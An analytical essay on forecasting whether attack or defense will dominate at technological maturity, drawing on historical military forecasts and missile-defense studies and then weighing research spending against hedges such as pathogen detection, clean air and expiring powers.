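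Many scholars who later looked for a general rule settled on the idea that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict* that this rule has met fundamental criticism. One problem is that railways made armies more mobile but mostly helped defenders in the First World War, because defenders could bring up reserves by train faster than attackers could advance on foot.

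The advantage of defense did not last either. In 1918 German troops restored movement with new tactics, light machine guns and mortars, and tanks and aircraft later did much more to restore it. France had learned from 1914 and prepared for another defensive war, but Germany defeated it in six weeks in 1940.

In October 2021, Hammes also predicted that cheap drones and constant surveillance would make movement so dangerous that defense would again dominate on land. Russia invaded Ukraine four months later, and after some rapid advances by both sides in 2022, the front largely froze under drone surveillance. This fits his forecast well, but it tested the forecast only a few months ahead, on weapons that already existed. He also limited the forecast to wars between major powers, so it has no bearing on small groups.

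### The bomber and radar

In November 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that defenders would have to search many cubic miles of cloud for a few aircraft that flew about as fast as their own fighters. In 1937 British planners estimated that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people, extrapolating from a few raids in the First World War. German bombing and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War.

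The casualty forecast extrapolated from a few raids to a long campaign, which made it unreliable. Baldwin's argument failed because he assumed that defenders would always have to search by eye and ear. Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio "death ray" could disable aircraft. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it would take far too much power, but that an aircraft should reflect enough of an ordinary radio beam for a receiver to detect it. Within weeks they detected a bomber this way. By 1940, controllers could use radar to send fighters directly to the attackers.

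Wilkins did small-scale exploratory engineering, and both of his conclusions held up. Baldwin's geometry was also sound, but he wrongly concluded that no method could find the bombers because no known method could. Somebody found one 27 months later.

Many bombers did get through, especially at night, but the defenders' main achievement was to inflict losses that few air forces could sustain. If 5% of bombers are lost on each mission, only about 28% of crews survive 25 missions (0.95²⁵). But 95% of the bombers still reach their targets each time, and once each could carry a nuclear bomb, that was enough to destroy a country. A forecast that was badly wrong in 1940 was close to right by the 1950s because one successful attacker could do far more harm, not because radar had got worse.

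### Nitze's test

Missile defense provides the best-documented forecasts. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a system to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that his adviser Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, about moving gradually from nuclear threats toward defenses. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Nitze said the defenses should be deployed only if they were feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin".

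A press clipping from the time, which the Reagan Library (2025) has put online, explains the last condition. Overwhelming the defense had to cost the Soviets more than maintaining it would cost the United States. In symbols, if an attacker can add one more missile for a cost of a, and the defender must then spend d to restore the same protection, the defense passes only if

d < a

This is a better test than comparing total budgets because it accounts for the opponent's reply. If d is larger than a, the attacker can win the race by continuing to build, unless the defender is much richer. Survivability also matters, because an attacker who can cheaply destroy the defense doesn't need to overwhelm it.

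People at the time disagreed about whether SDI would pass. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that changing technology had removed cost as a reason to oppose SDI. It also quoted a Soviet source, who was not neutral, as estimating that effective countermeasures would cost 1% to 2% as much as the defense. The head of the program expected the government to be able to decide by the early 1990s whether to deploy it.

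### The 1987 study

In 1987 a group convened by the American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of American physicists, examined lasers and particle beams as weapons against missiles. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, compared what each device had achieved with what it would need to achieve:

| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
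|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times the power |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses) | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times the energy |
| Neutral particle beam | Beams of several hundred million electronvolts, but at a hundredth of the current needed | About 100 times the voltage and running time, at the necessary current |

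The group found too little information to decide whether such a defense was possible, and estimated that researchers would need a decade or more of intensive work before anyone could make an informed decision. It did not estimate the cost, because nobody knew what the hardware would be.

Its finding on survivability depended less on the state of the art. A laser too weak to destroy a missile might still destroy the defense's satellites, because they follow known orbits and have delicate mirrors. As lasers improve, they could therefore threaten the defense before they are good enough to destroy missiles for it. The group also calculated that Soviet missiles could release half a million or more warheads and decoys. Even if the defense destroyed 80% of the missiles as they climbed, it would still have to tell warheads from decoys among at least 100,000 objects.

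Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos disputed the study in a 70-page response and in a published debate with its chairmen, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987). Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people almost inevitably read such a document politically. While the physicists were working, the SDI program shifted its short-term plans toward interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, which the group had not been asked to evaluate.

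Almost four decades later, the group's caution looks justified. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) finds that a laser would need about 3 megawatts of power and would have to stay on a missile for 5 to 20 seconds. The US Navy's current ship-mounted laser has 60 kilowatts. An aircraft with a megawatt-class iodine laser did shoot down a short-range missile in a 2010 test, but the Pentagon then cancelled the program as impractical. The group deserves only moderate credit, because "not soon" is usually a safe prediction about an ambitious weapon, and research after the Cold War was less intensive than the group had assumed.

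### The 2025 study

The 2025 study, a revision of one from 2022, examines whether the United States could, within the next 15 years, stop one North Korean intercontinental missile or ten launched in quick succession. It does not cover the larger, more advanced forces of Russia and China.

The existing system has 44 ground-based interceptors, which have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, all under favorable conditions. If each had a 55% chance of success in a real attack, independently of the others, four would stop one warhead about 96% of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). Against ten warheads, the defenders would use 40 of their 44 interceptors and still have a one-in-three chance of letting at least one warhead through. One convincing decoy per missile would double the number of targets. The failures may not be independent, because a design flaw or a good decoy could defeat all four interceptors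 at once.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases decoys. But each missile burns for only a few minutes, and most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. The American Physical Society gives these minimum numbers, assuming that every interceptor works and leaving Alaska and the northernmost cities undefended:

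| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The solid-fuel missile is harder to stop because it burns for about 170 seconds instead of 289. North Korea first tested one in 2023, a year after the original study came out, and this single change by the attacker made the necessary defense at least four times as large.

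Deploying a system of 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each of the ten missiles. Another missile costs the attacker about $20 million. The defender must therefore spend 500 to 900 times as much as the attacker, which the study rounds to 1,000, so the system fails Nitze's test.

That ratio could change a lot. SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $3 million per tonne to build and launch, less than a tenth of the figure in the study's estimate. If interceptors were as cheap, the ratio would fall to about 50. For it to fall to 1, interceptors would have to cost about $60 per kilogram, including launch. But if advanced manufacturing eventually makes everything cost little more than its materials, missiles would get cheaper too. For each extra missile, the defender needs about 330 tonnes of interceptors and supporting equipment in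 orbit. The $20 million missile price is based on the American Minuteman III, which weighs about 36 tonnes. At equal prices per kilogram, the defender would still pay about nine times as much, so most of today's ratio comes from prices, but some comes from geometry.

Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the US Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the original study. The revision did not persuade politicians either. Three months after it appeared, President Donald Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a much larger system priced at $175 billion, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. The study's 15-year forecast will not be fully tested until 2040.

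### A model for studying the mature balance

These studies come closer than any other work to what a civilization would want before committing to an architecture. They specify the attacker, the number of missiles, the period and what counts as success. Their guesses often favored the defense, so the finding that it would fail is more convincing. Nitze's test made everyone consider how the other side would respond. Physicists have also returned to the subject several times since 1987, so readers can compare the studies.

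The main difference is that "a hundred times too weak" describes technology at a particular time and would mean nothing at technological maturity. Someone using these studies to think about maturity would have to discard most of the numbers and keep the reasons that don't depend on the date. For example, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in a vacuum, so decoys are cheap, and satellites keep moving away from the place they are supposed to guard. Even these reasons apply only to known types of defense. A mature defender might protect people with something other than interceptors, as radar replaced the search by eye.

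North Korea also differs from the small groups whose threat is used to argue for central authority, because threats can deter its government and satellites can see its missiles. Missile defense is also only one domain, and experienced physicists needed many pages to reach a firm answer covering a 15-year period.

### Does the balance ever change much?

One response to this difficulty is to trust the long-run average. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes" (December 2023) that technological revolutions have hardly affected the balance. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a visible rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war each year swings widely but shows almost no trend from 1400 to 2013,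 even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Tabarrok suggested that the balance stays stable because every attacker also has to defend, so a new technology rarely helps only one side.

Critics replied that deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. In the First World War, defense was strong, yet deaths were enormous. Death rates may mostly reflect how many lives a nation will sacrifice before it gives up. Cyber damage is a similarly poor measure, because people put valuable things online only when they can defend them. Modern encryption favors defenders far more than the codes of the 1940s did, but Tabarrok's measure of cyber damage would barely reflect that change.

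The critics also pointed out that only survivors can draw such a graph. Even without that bias, most of the graph's six centuries are irrelevant, because nobody could have destroyed civilization before 1945. About 80 years without a catastrophe show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk has been below about 4% (3/80), and a steady 4% risk would leave a 2% chance of surviving a century.

In a follow-up essay, Tabarrok compared fears about the balance with predictions that the world would collapse when oil ran short. Those predictions ignored substitutes. If oil doubles in price from $100 to $200, a plastics maker who can use $150 of vegetable oil instead pays only $150. Likewise, if $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any protection that cost less than the carrier. The harm people get by extrapolating the attack alone is therefore only an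 upper bound:

loss = min(V, D)

where V is the value of what the attacker could destroy and D is the cost of the cheapest defense that works.

This correction is useful and explains why so many alarming forecasts fail. But the formula holds only if a working defense exists and the defender has time to install it. Otherwise the loss is V, which in this case is civilization.

The most important objection is that a single temporary period of offensive advantage could do permanent harm. Conquered peoples did not benefit when the balance later returned. The argument that every attacker must also defend is also weak when the attacker is a fanatic who does not want to survive or an AI that does not need breathable air. The long record is a good reason to doubt predictions of frequent disaster, but it can't rule out one disaster from which civilization never recovers.

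### Forecasts over decades

Studies of expert prediction in general have had mixed results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts on average did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Tetlock and colleagues later checked forecasts that looked as far as 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat nonspecialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

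Technology has been somewhat easier to predict. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel that Richard Albright convened in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were fairly accurate overall, and clearly more accurate for information technology than for devices meant to have physical effects.

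Recent AI forecasts have erred in the opposite direction from Kahn and Wiener's. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress. The public and "superforecasters", people who excel in forecasting contests, missed by the most. AI experts came closer. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

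These errors about speed are a reason to rely less on a finding such as "not within 15 years", because it depends on research being slow, and AI may speed that research up.

### How much to believe a careful study

Different parts of a forecast have earned different amounts of trust:

| Kind of claim | Record |
|---|---|
| Physical bounds, such as the power a death ray would need | Good if the margin is wide, though physicists can omit something, as with Castle Bravo |
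| Which side pays more at the margin | Fairly good when the gap is very large; the exact ratio changes with prices and with the attacker's next move |
| When a technology will arrive | Poor, with errors in both directions |
| That nobody will find a defense | Poor, as with the bomber |
| How governments will respond | Worst |

Missile defense also illustrates the last row. In 1985 Soviet officials argued that SDI would force them to build more missiles. Instead they signed a treaty in 1991 to cut their arsenal, and the Soviet Union dissolved that year. A buildup came later, and the American Physical Society attributes some of Russia's new weapons, and possibly China's hundreds of new missile silos, to worry about American defenses.

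Many of the errors also supported what the people who made them wanted. Generals who believed in attack wanted to attack, air forces wanted bombers, and supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative wanted to build it.

A careful study would probably have a 55% to 75% chance of correctly predicting whether attack or defense will win at technological maturity, compared with 50% for guessing. The upper figure is a little below the 80% accuracy that Kahn and Wiener achieved in their best field over about 30 years, because maturity is further away and the prediction would also depend on harder fields. The lower figure is close to 50% because much of the prediction would depend on undiscovered defenses and on politics, where experts have done little better than chance. It is still above 50% because some of the argument can rest on physics.

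This range is a judgment based on very little data. Seven of the forecasts above came from the general staffs, Bloch (on tactics), Baldwin, the Heritage Foundation, the head of SDI, the 1987 physicists and Hammes. On a generous reading, three were right, and with so few cases the true rate for such forecasts could be anywhere from 10% to 82%. Those three were also the most careful, but it is easy to call a forecast careful after it has come true. The seven are famous cases, not a random sample, and none concerned technological maturity.

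A study can do much better on narrower claims. A finding that rests on a physical bound with a hundredfold margin might deserve 90% confidence or more, so the authors should report such findings separately. If they give only a single verdict on the overall balance between attack and defense, with 95% confidence, a funder should have at most 75% confidence in it unless the authors can show that almost all of the verdict follows from physical bounds.

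## How much to spend on the answer and how much on preparing for both

Even a study that is right three times in four is worth paying for only if its result could change what people do. Decision analysts define the value of information as how much better they expect a decision to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first. If a civilization would choose the same security architecture whatever the study found, the study has no value for that choice, even if it is correct.

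### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each figure in the table is the chance of a lasting good outcome. "Offense wins" means that at technological maturity a small group would have the resources to carry out some attack that nobody would have the resources to stop.

| Architecture | If offense wins | If defense wins |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Pluralistic | 0.10 | 0.90 |

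Suppose the probability that offense wins is 0.4. Then the two architectures offer:

Centralized: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.53

Pluralistic: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.58

Without research, civilization should choose pluralism, though this has a 40% chance of leading to the worst cell in the table. If it knew for certain which side would win, it would centralize when offense wins and stay pluralistic when defense wins. Averaged over the two possible answers, its prospects would be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74, which is 0.16 higher than if it chose pluralism without research. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.16, and no real study can be worth more.

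Suppose a study is right 75% of the time, whichever side wins. In 100 cases, offense wins in 40, and the study correctly reports this in 30 of them. Defense wins in the other 60, but the study wrongly reports offense in 15. So it reports offense 45 times and is right in two-thirds of those. After such a report, the outlook is 0.52 under centralization and only 0.37 under pluralism, so civilization should centralize. When the study reports defense, it is right 82% of the time, and the outlook under pluralism is 0.75. Averaged over both reports, the outlook is about 0.65, which is about 0.07 higher than without the study.

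A study's value falls quickly as its accuracy drops. If its accuracy is a and people follow its advice, the outlook is 0.37 + 0.37a, which exceeds 0.58 only when a is above about 57%. The plausible range for a careful study was 55% to 75%. In this example, the study is worth nothing at 55%, 0.03 at 65%, and more than twice that at 75%, so a funder has good reason to pay for better reviewers before paying for more pages.

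### What a hedge does to the value of research

A hedge is a measure taken now that limits the loss if the chosen architecture turns out to be wrong. Suppose a hedge such as a combination of clean air and fast vaccines would raise the pluralistic outcome from 0.10 to 0.35 if offense wins. The expected value of pluralism would then rise from 0.58 to 0.68, a gain of 0.10 that doesn't depend on anyone learning which side wins.

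It also makes the 75% study worthless. When the study reports offense, pluralism with the hedge offers 0.53 and centralization 0.52, so civilization should stay pluralistic. It should do the same when the study reports defense. Since neither result changes the choice, there is no reason to pay for the study. With a weaker hedge, which raises the outcome only to 0.15, the study is still worth most of what it was:

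| Pluralistic outcome if offense wins | Gain from the hedge alone | Further gain from the 75% study | Accuracy a study needs to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no hedge) | – | 0.07 | 57% |
| 0.15 (weak hedge) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.35 (strong hedge) | 0.10 | 0 | 78% |

Research is worth more when the available hedges are weak or require giving up too much. If the strong hedge meant giving up other things worth 0.12, nobody should adopt it, and the study would be worth 0.07 again.

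The rule has an exception for hedges that improve the architecture civilization would otherwise reject. Suppose the strong hedge is in place and central authority can also be made easier to dissolve, so that centralization offers 0.70 instead of 0.55 if defense wins. If the study reports that offense will win, centralization then offers 0.57 and pluralism 0.53. The study can therefore change the choice again, which makes it worth about 0.015.

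Research on the hedges themselves may be a better use of money than research on the balance. Suppose a hedge costs the equivalent of 0.05 and is equally likely to be strong or weak. Leaving aside any study of the balance, buying the hedge untested gains 0.01 on average. A test that reveals its strength beforehand raises this to 0.025, because civilization would buy the hedge only if it were strong. It is also much easier to find out whether a filter stops airborne viruses in a real school than whether offense will win at technological maturity.

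### Will the answer arrive in time?

A study can't improve a choice that has already been made, so its expected value has to be multiplied by its chance of finishing in time. If the 75% study has a 40% chance of doing so, its expected gain in the unhedged example falls from 0.07 to 0.027. A quick study that is right only 65% of the time but has a 90% chance of finishing in time has the same expected gain. The quick study would cost less, so a funder should usually start with it.

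Most hedges can be finished after the choice is made. Air-cleaning equipment installed ten years after civilization settles on pluralism still helps, as long as it is in place before an attack. This is another reason to prefer hedges when nobody knows how soon the choice will come.

### From probabilities to budgets

Turning a gain of 0.07 into a sum of money requires a price for civilization, and nobody agrees on one. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, a paper on global catastrophic risk (GCR), notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett's way around this is to ask how much a funder could spend on research and still get as much protection per dollar as the best option offers today. For a single case the answer is:

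W = c₁ × (r₂ / r₁) − c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the option that looks best before the research, and r₁ is the risk it removes. The quantities c₂ and r₂ are the same for the option that looks best afterwards. If today's best option removes one percentage point of risk for $10 billion, and research would reveal one that removes 1.5 points for the same price, the research is worth up to $5 billion.

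Barrett tried this on asteroids, comets and nuclear war, with deliberately simple inputs and two possible protections. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, and storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion. Tracking gave about 20 times as much protection per dollar as stored food when the model included only asteroids and comets. Adding nuclear war made stored food the better option, because it would also help people survive a war, and raised the value of perfect information from $400 million to $2 billion.

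So a funder who studied one threat in depth could rank the protections wrongly, even if the study was good. Barrett recommends starting with rough ranges for every threat and protection, then adding detail wherever a value-of-information calculation shows it would help most. This approach suits the question of whether attack or defense will win at technological maturity, because a domain nobody examined could reverse the answer.

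*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations count for nothing, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive today. Its main calculation for the United States uses cautious assumptions, and a $400 billion package that cuts the risk by one in 1,000 over a decade still narrowly passes a standard cost-benefit test. At that rate, even a study that reduced the risk by one in a million would be worth $400 million. Cost is therefore unlikely to rule out a study. Competent researchers and political attention are much scarcer, and preparing for both outcomes requires them too.

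### Hedges that help under either answer

The best hedges would be worth having whichever side wins. The dollar figures below are rough, and some rest on assumed prices.

**Pathogen detection.** Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travelers and look for anything spreading exponentially, without knowing in advance what it is. If an outbreak doubles every three days, noticing it at one infection per 100,000 people instead of one per 1,000 gains about 20 days. Those days could decide whether people get masks and stay home before they are infected if offense wins, and the system would still detect ordinary pandemics if defense wins. Several countries could each run its own system. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness as a whole, including vaccines and tests, but Congress never provided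 most of the money.

**Clean indoor air.** Commercial buildings in the United States have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. If filters or germicidal lamps cost $2 per square foot, which is an assumption, equipping all of them would cost nearly $200 billion, not counting running costs or homes. If this halved infections, it would stop a pathogen that each patient normally passes to 1.8 others, but a patient who would have infected ten people would still infect five. Adding masks that block 80% of the remaining infections would reduce that five to one, the point at which an outbreak stops growing. Clean air may therefore be a weak hedge against the worst pathogens on its own but a useful part of a strong one that includes masks. It would also prevent a lot of flu and colds every year, even if no attack came.

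**Verified software.** The proof for the seL4 operating-system core cost about $460 per line of code, assuming $200,000 per person-year. At that rate, the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would cost about $18 billion to verify, and probably more, since larger programs are harder to verify. AI should make verification much cheaper. Meanwhile, a funder could begin with the small pieces of code that control access to power grids, DNA synthesizers and AI data centers. Verified code would also help a central authority by making its own systems harder to capture.

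Ways to verify treaties are useful whether offense or defense wins. If offense wins, rivals who can verify each other's promises have a way to stop dangerous work without one of them conquering the rest, and if defense wins, they can still use verification to avoid a wasteful arms race. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends about €150 million a year from its regular budget on checking that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff and a budget of roughly $2 million. For agreements on AI, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that countries could check compliance by tracking computing hardware, AI researchers or both.

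**Powers that expire.** Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a fixed period, for example 20 years, unless somebody reauthorizes them. The period could also be measured in computation, since AI might bring decades of change in a single year. One precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent terms began five years later, and those terms took effect four years after that. An expiry clause is easy to write and mainly limits the loss if civilization centralizes when defense would have won anyway. But those in power can remove it. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

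The value of each of these measures depends on which others are in place. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, once society has eliminated the threat of catastrophic climate change, it should be somewhat less willing to pay to deflect asteroids, because it faces less risk overall. But when several kinds of attack could each end civilization, blocking one can make blocking another more valuable. Suppose two routes of attack are open, and each has an independent 50% chance of destroying civilization. The chance of survival is 25%. Closing one route raises it to 50%, and closing the other then raises it to 100%, so the second measure is worth twice as much as the first. Somebody who judged each measure alone might wrongly reject both.

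Hedges can also backfire. The Course Correct points out that defensive weapons such as missile interceptors can be very destabilizing, and argues that people worried about catastrophe put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions. It gives an invented example in which a country's new walls make a neighbor's biological weapons safer to use, and the solution might be as simple as an alliance with that neighbor. A budget for hedges should therefore fund some diplomacy as well as engineering.

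### How much research does each dollar buy?

Nobody knows whether settling the mature balance would take $1 million or $10 billion, or whether any sum would be enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on such questions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for cases like this. If the required spending could plausibly lie anywhere between x and y, and no order of magnitude in that range is more likely than another, then the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is:

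P = ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points. Going from $1 million to $10 million therefore helps as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, though the second step costs a thousand times more. This is the main reason to do the cheap work first. Cotton-Barratt extends similar reasoning from single problems to whole fields of research.

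The model is meant for cases where we know very little, and better information should replace it. Cotton-Barratt notes that it fails if part of the job has a known minimum cost. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, everyone could see that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not vaccinate the world. The formula also assumes that an answer exists within the range. If there is only a 60% chance of that, every figure falls by 40%.

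Learning slightly sooner whether attack or defense will win at technological maturity is worth little unless the choice of security architecture falls between the earlier date and the date we would otherwise have learned the answer. Research into nuclear fusion is different, because most of its return comes from having fusion power slightly sooner. In a related essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates that each extra dollar spent on fusion research returns about $22, assuming that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold.

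### Buy the labor now or later?

AI is making research labor much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes work by the research group Epoch AI and estimates that the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

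Suppose a funder has $10 million to study whether attack or defense will win at technological maturity, and the cost of answering that question at today's prices lies somewhere in the range above. Spending everything now gives a 25% chance of an answer. If all the work were AI labor, the same money would buy as much in a year as $130 million does today, and the chance would be 53%. Waiting would be better unless the chance of having to choose how to secure civilization during that year was more than about 53%.

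That calculation overstates the benefit of waiting, because much of the cost would not fall. If half the budget goes to laboratory tests and human reviewers whose prices stay the same, a year's delay raises the chance only from 25% to 32%. The funder should then wait only if the chance of an early choice is below about 21%.

The figure of 13 is doubtful for other reasons too. Roodman and Bye found that the price for any one level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but less than five-fold a year two years later. They also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. A reader commented on their essay that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that investors are subsidizing the prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running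 benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because developers kept using larger models. A study that always needs the newest model may therefore not get much cheaper.

Ord reached a similar division of labor in 2014 without relying on cheap AI. People see distant threats poorly, so specialized research done early can easily address the wrong problem. Ord thought it quite plausible that such work is worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later, while early work that sets the direction or attracts more people could be worth ten times as much. Specialized work may still need to start early if it has many steps that must be done in order, as with negotiations, long animal studies and building secure laboratories.

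Ord credits Cotton-Barratt with another exception. If the deadline comes early, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra contribution counts for more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that civilization chooses soon, after $10 million of research, and an 80% chance that it chooses later, after $1 billion. In the model above, an extra dollar's effect is inversely proportional to the total spent. A dollar aimed at the early case is then worth 25 times as much as one aimed at the later case (0.2/10 against 0.8/1,000).

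The forum essay *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends leaving to future AI the questions that can wait, but still doing a little initial analysis now in case the judgment that they can wait is wrong. A reader's reply argues that the prospect of future AI should only partly discourage people from working on a question now. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do over a hundred times as much work on the question, and a 50% chance that it will do none, then working on it now loses only about half its value.

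People disagree about when to spend philanthropic money for the same reasons. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about unfinished research, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most of it while AI is rapidly improving itself, when investments might have grown 10 to 100 times. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that donors should spend while people still have power to influence events, and that gifts made now create better opportunities over the next few years. The reply is convincing for hedges, because they take years to build and need human institutions to adopt them. Saving makes more sense for theoretical research, if somebody has framed the question and can release the money quickly.

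Governments face a version of this problem throughout AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Framing the question now takes little work and doesn't lock in any measures. Most of the AI labor can come later, unless there are signs that the choice will have to be made before then.

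### Guesses, and people who misuse answers

Nobody can measure the probabilities in the worked example, and a small change in them could reverse the recommendation. Without a hedge, pluralism is better only if the probability that offense wins is below about 47%, so someone who guessed 50% instead of 40% would centralize. The strong hedge raises that threshold to 70%. This may be the best argument for hedges, because people who disagree about the odds could then agree on what to do, even if none of their guesses is right.

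The same method shows when a study could matter. In the unhedged example, the 75% study can change the choice if the initial probability that offense wins is between about 23% and 72%. Outside that range, the study's evidence is too weak to justify a different choice. With the strong hedge, the study matters only if the initial probability is above about 44%. A funder can repeat this calculation with several people's estimates in an afternoon. If the study would not change the choice under any of them, the funder doesn't need to settle whose estimate is best.

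Decision-makers may also ignore the result. Barrett observes that no single well-funded actor is responsible for reducing global catastrophic risk. Many agencies, companies and individuals with small budgets and other aims make the decisions. If the 75% study has a 50% chance of arriving in time and a 30% chance that decision-makers follow it, its gain in the unhedged example falls from 0.07 to about 0.01. A funder can raise the chance that they follow it by involving them from the start and asking which finding would change their plans. If no finding would, the money should go to hedges such as air filters, which work even if decision-makers ignore the study.

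A government or company might use a finding that offense wins to justify seizing power. In the example, one in three reports of offense is false, and a central authority created by force would probably be worse than one created by agreement. Suppose the outlook under an authority created by force is only 0.30, whichever side wins. If every report of offense led to such a seizure, the overall outlook would fall to 0.55, below the 0.58 that civilization had without the study. More information can therefore hurt everybody when the wrong person acts on it, even though it cannot hurt a single sensible decision-maker on average.

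Keeping the result secret would not solve this, because the people who knew it would probably be the ones best placed to seize power. It would be better to agree before the study on what a finding that offense wins would permit, who would hold the new powers and when those powers would end. Forethought lists protections against AI-assisted coups that would help: buying military AI from several suppliers, giving several branches of government oversight of it, and building AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. These protections are also hedges, worth having whether offense or defense wins.

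Finally, some hedges are themselves commitments, because they are hard to undo. Inspectors with access to every laboratory could become the central authority that the treaty was meant to make unnecessary. A network built to test sewage for viruses might later be used to test for drugs, and then for anything else a government wants to know about a neighborhood. Before paying for a hedge, a funder should ask whether several independent bodies could run it, whether it collects information about individuals, and whether anyone could shut it down in ten years. Clean air does well on all three questions. Worldwide tracking of computing hardware does less well. It may still be worth having, but the decision should account for the chance that it can't be undone.

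### A spending procedure

A foundation or government with a limited budget could proceed as follows.

1. **Scope the question cheaply.** Spend a few months and perhaps 2% of the budget. Name the decision, who will make it and when. Cover every domain roughly before studying any of them in depth. Fill in the table of outcomes with ranges from people who disagree, and calculate how accurate a study would have to be to change the choice.
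2. **Buy the hedges that pay under either answer.** Start with those that add the most protection per dollar and are easy to reverse. Check combinations as well as single measures, and recalculate after each purchase, because it changes the value of the rest.
3. **Test any hedge whose strength is in doubt** before paying for it on a large scale.
4. **Start the slow steps now**, such as negotiations, secure laboratories and long experiments.
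5. **Pay for deeper research only where a result could change the choice.** The study needs a realistic chance of being accurate enough, of finishing in time and of influencing somebody who would use it responsibly. If it fails on any of these, return the money to hedges.
6. **Hold a reserve for AI labor.** Decide beforehand what will release it, such as AI systems passing a test on similar questions with known answers, or signs that a government or company is about to impose an architecture.

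With $100 million, a reasonable first division might be $2 million for scoping, $70 million for hedges and tests of them, $8 million for the slow steps and $20 million in reserve. These shares are a judgment. Hedges get the most because they help even if the research fails, arrives late or persuades nobody. A foundation should spend the $70 million on trials, standards and designs that make it easier for governments to spend the billions needed, because $70 million would not clean the air of one large country. If the scoping finds that the good hedges are too expensive or don't work, and that a fairly accurate study could be ready in time, much more of the money should go to research.
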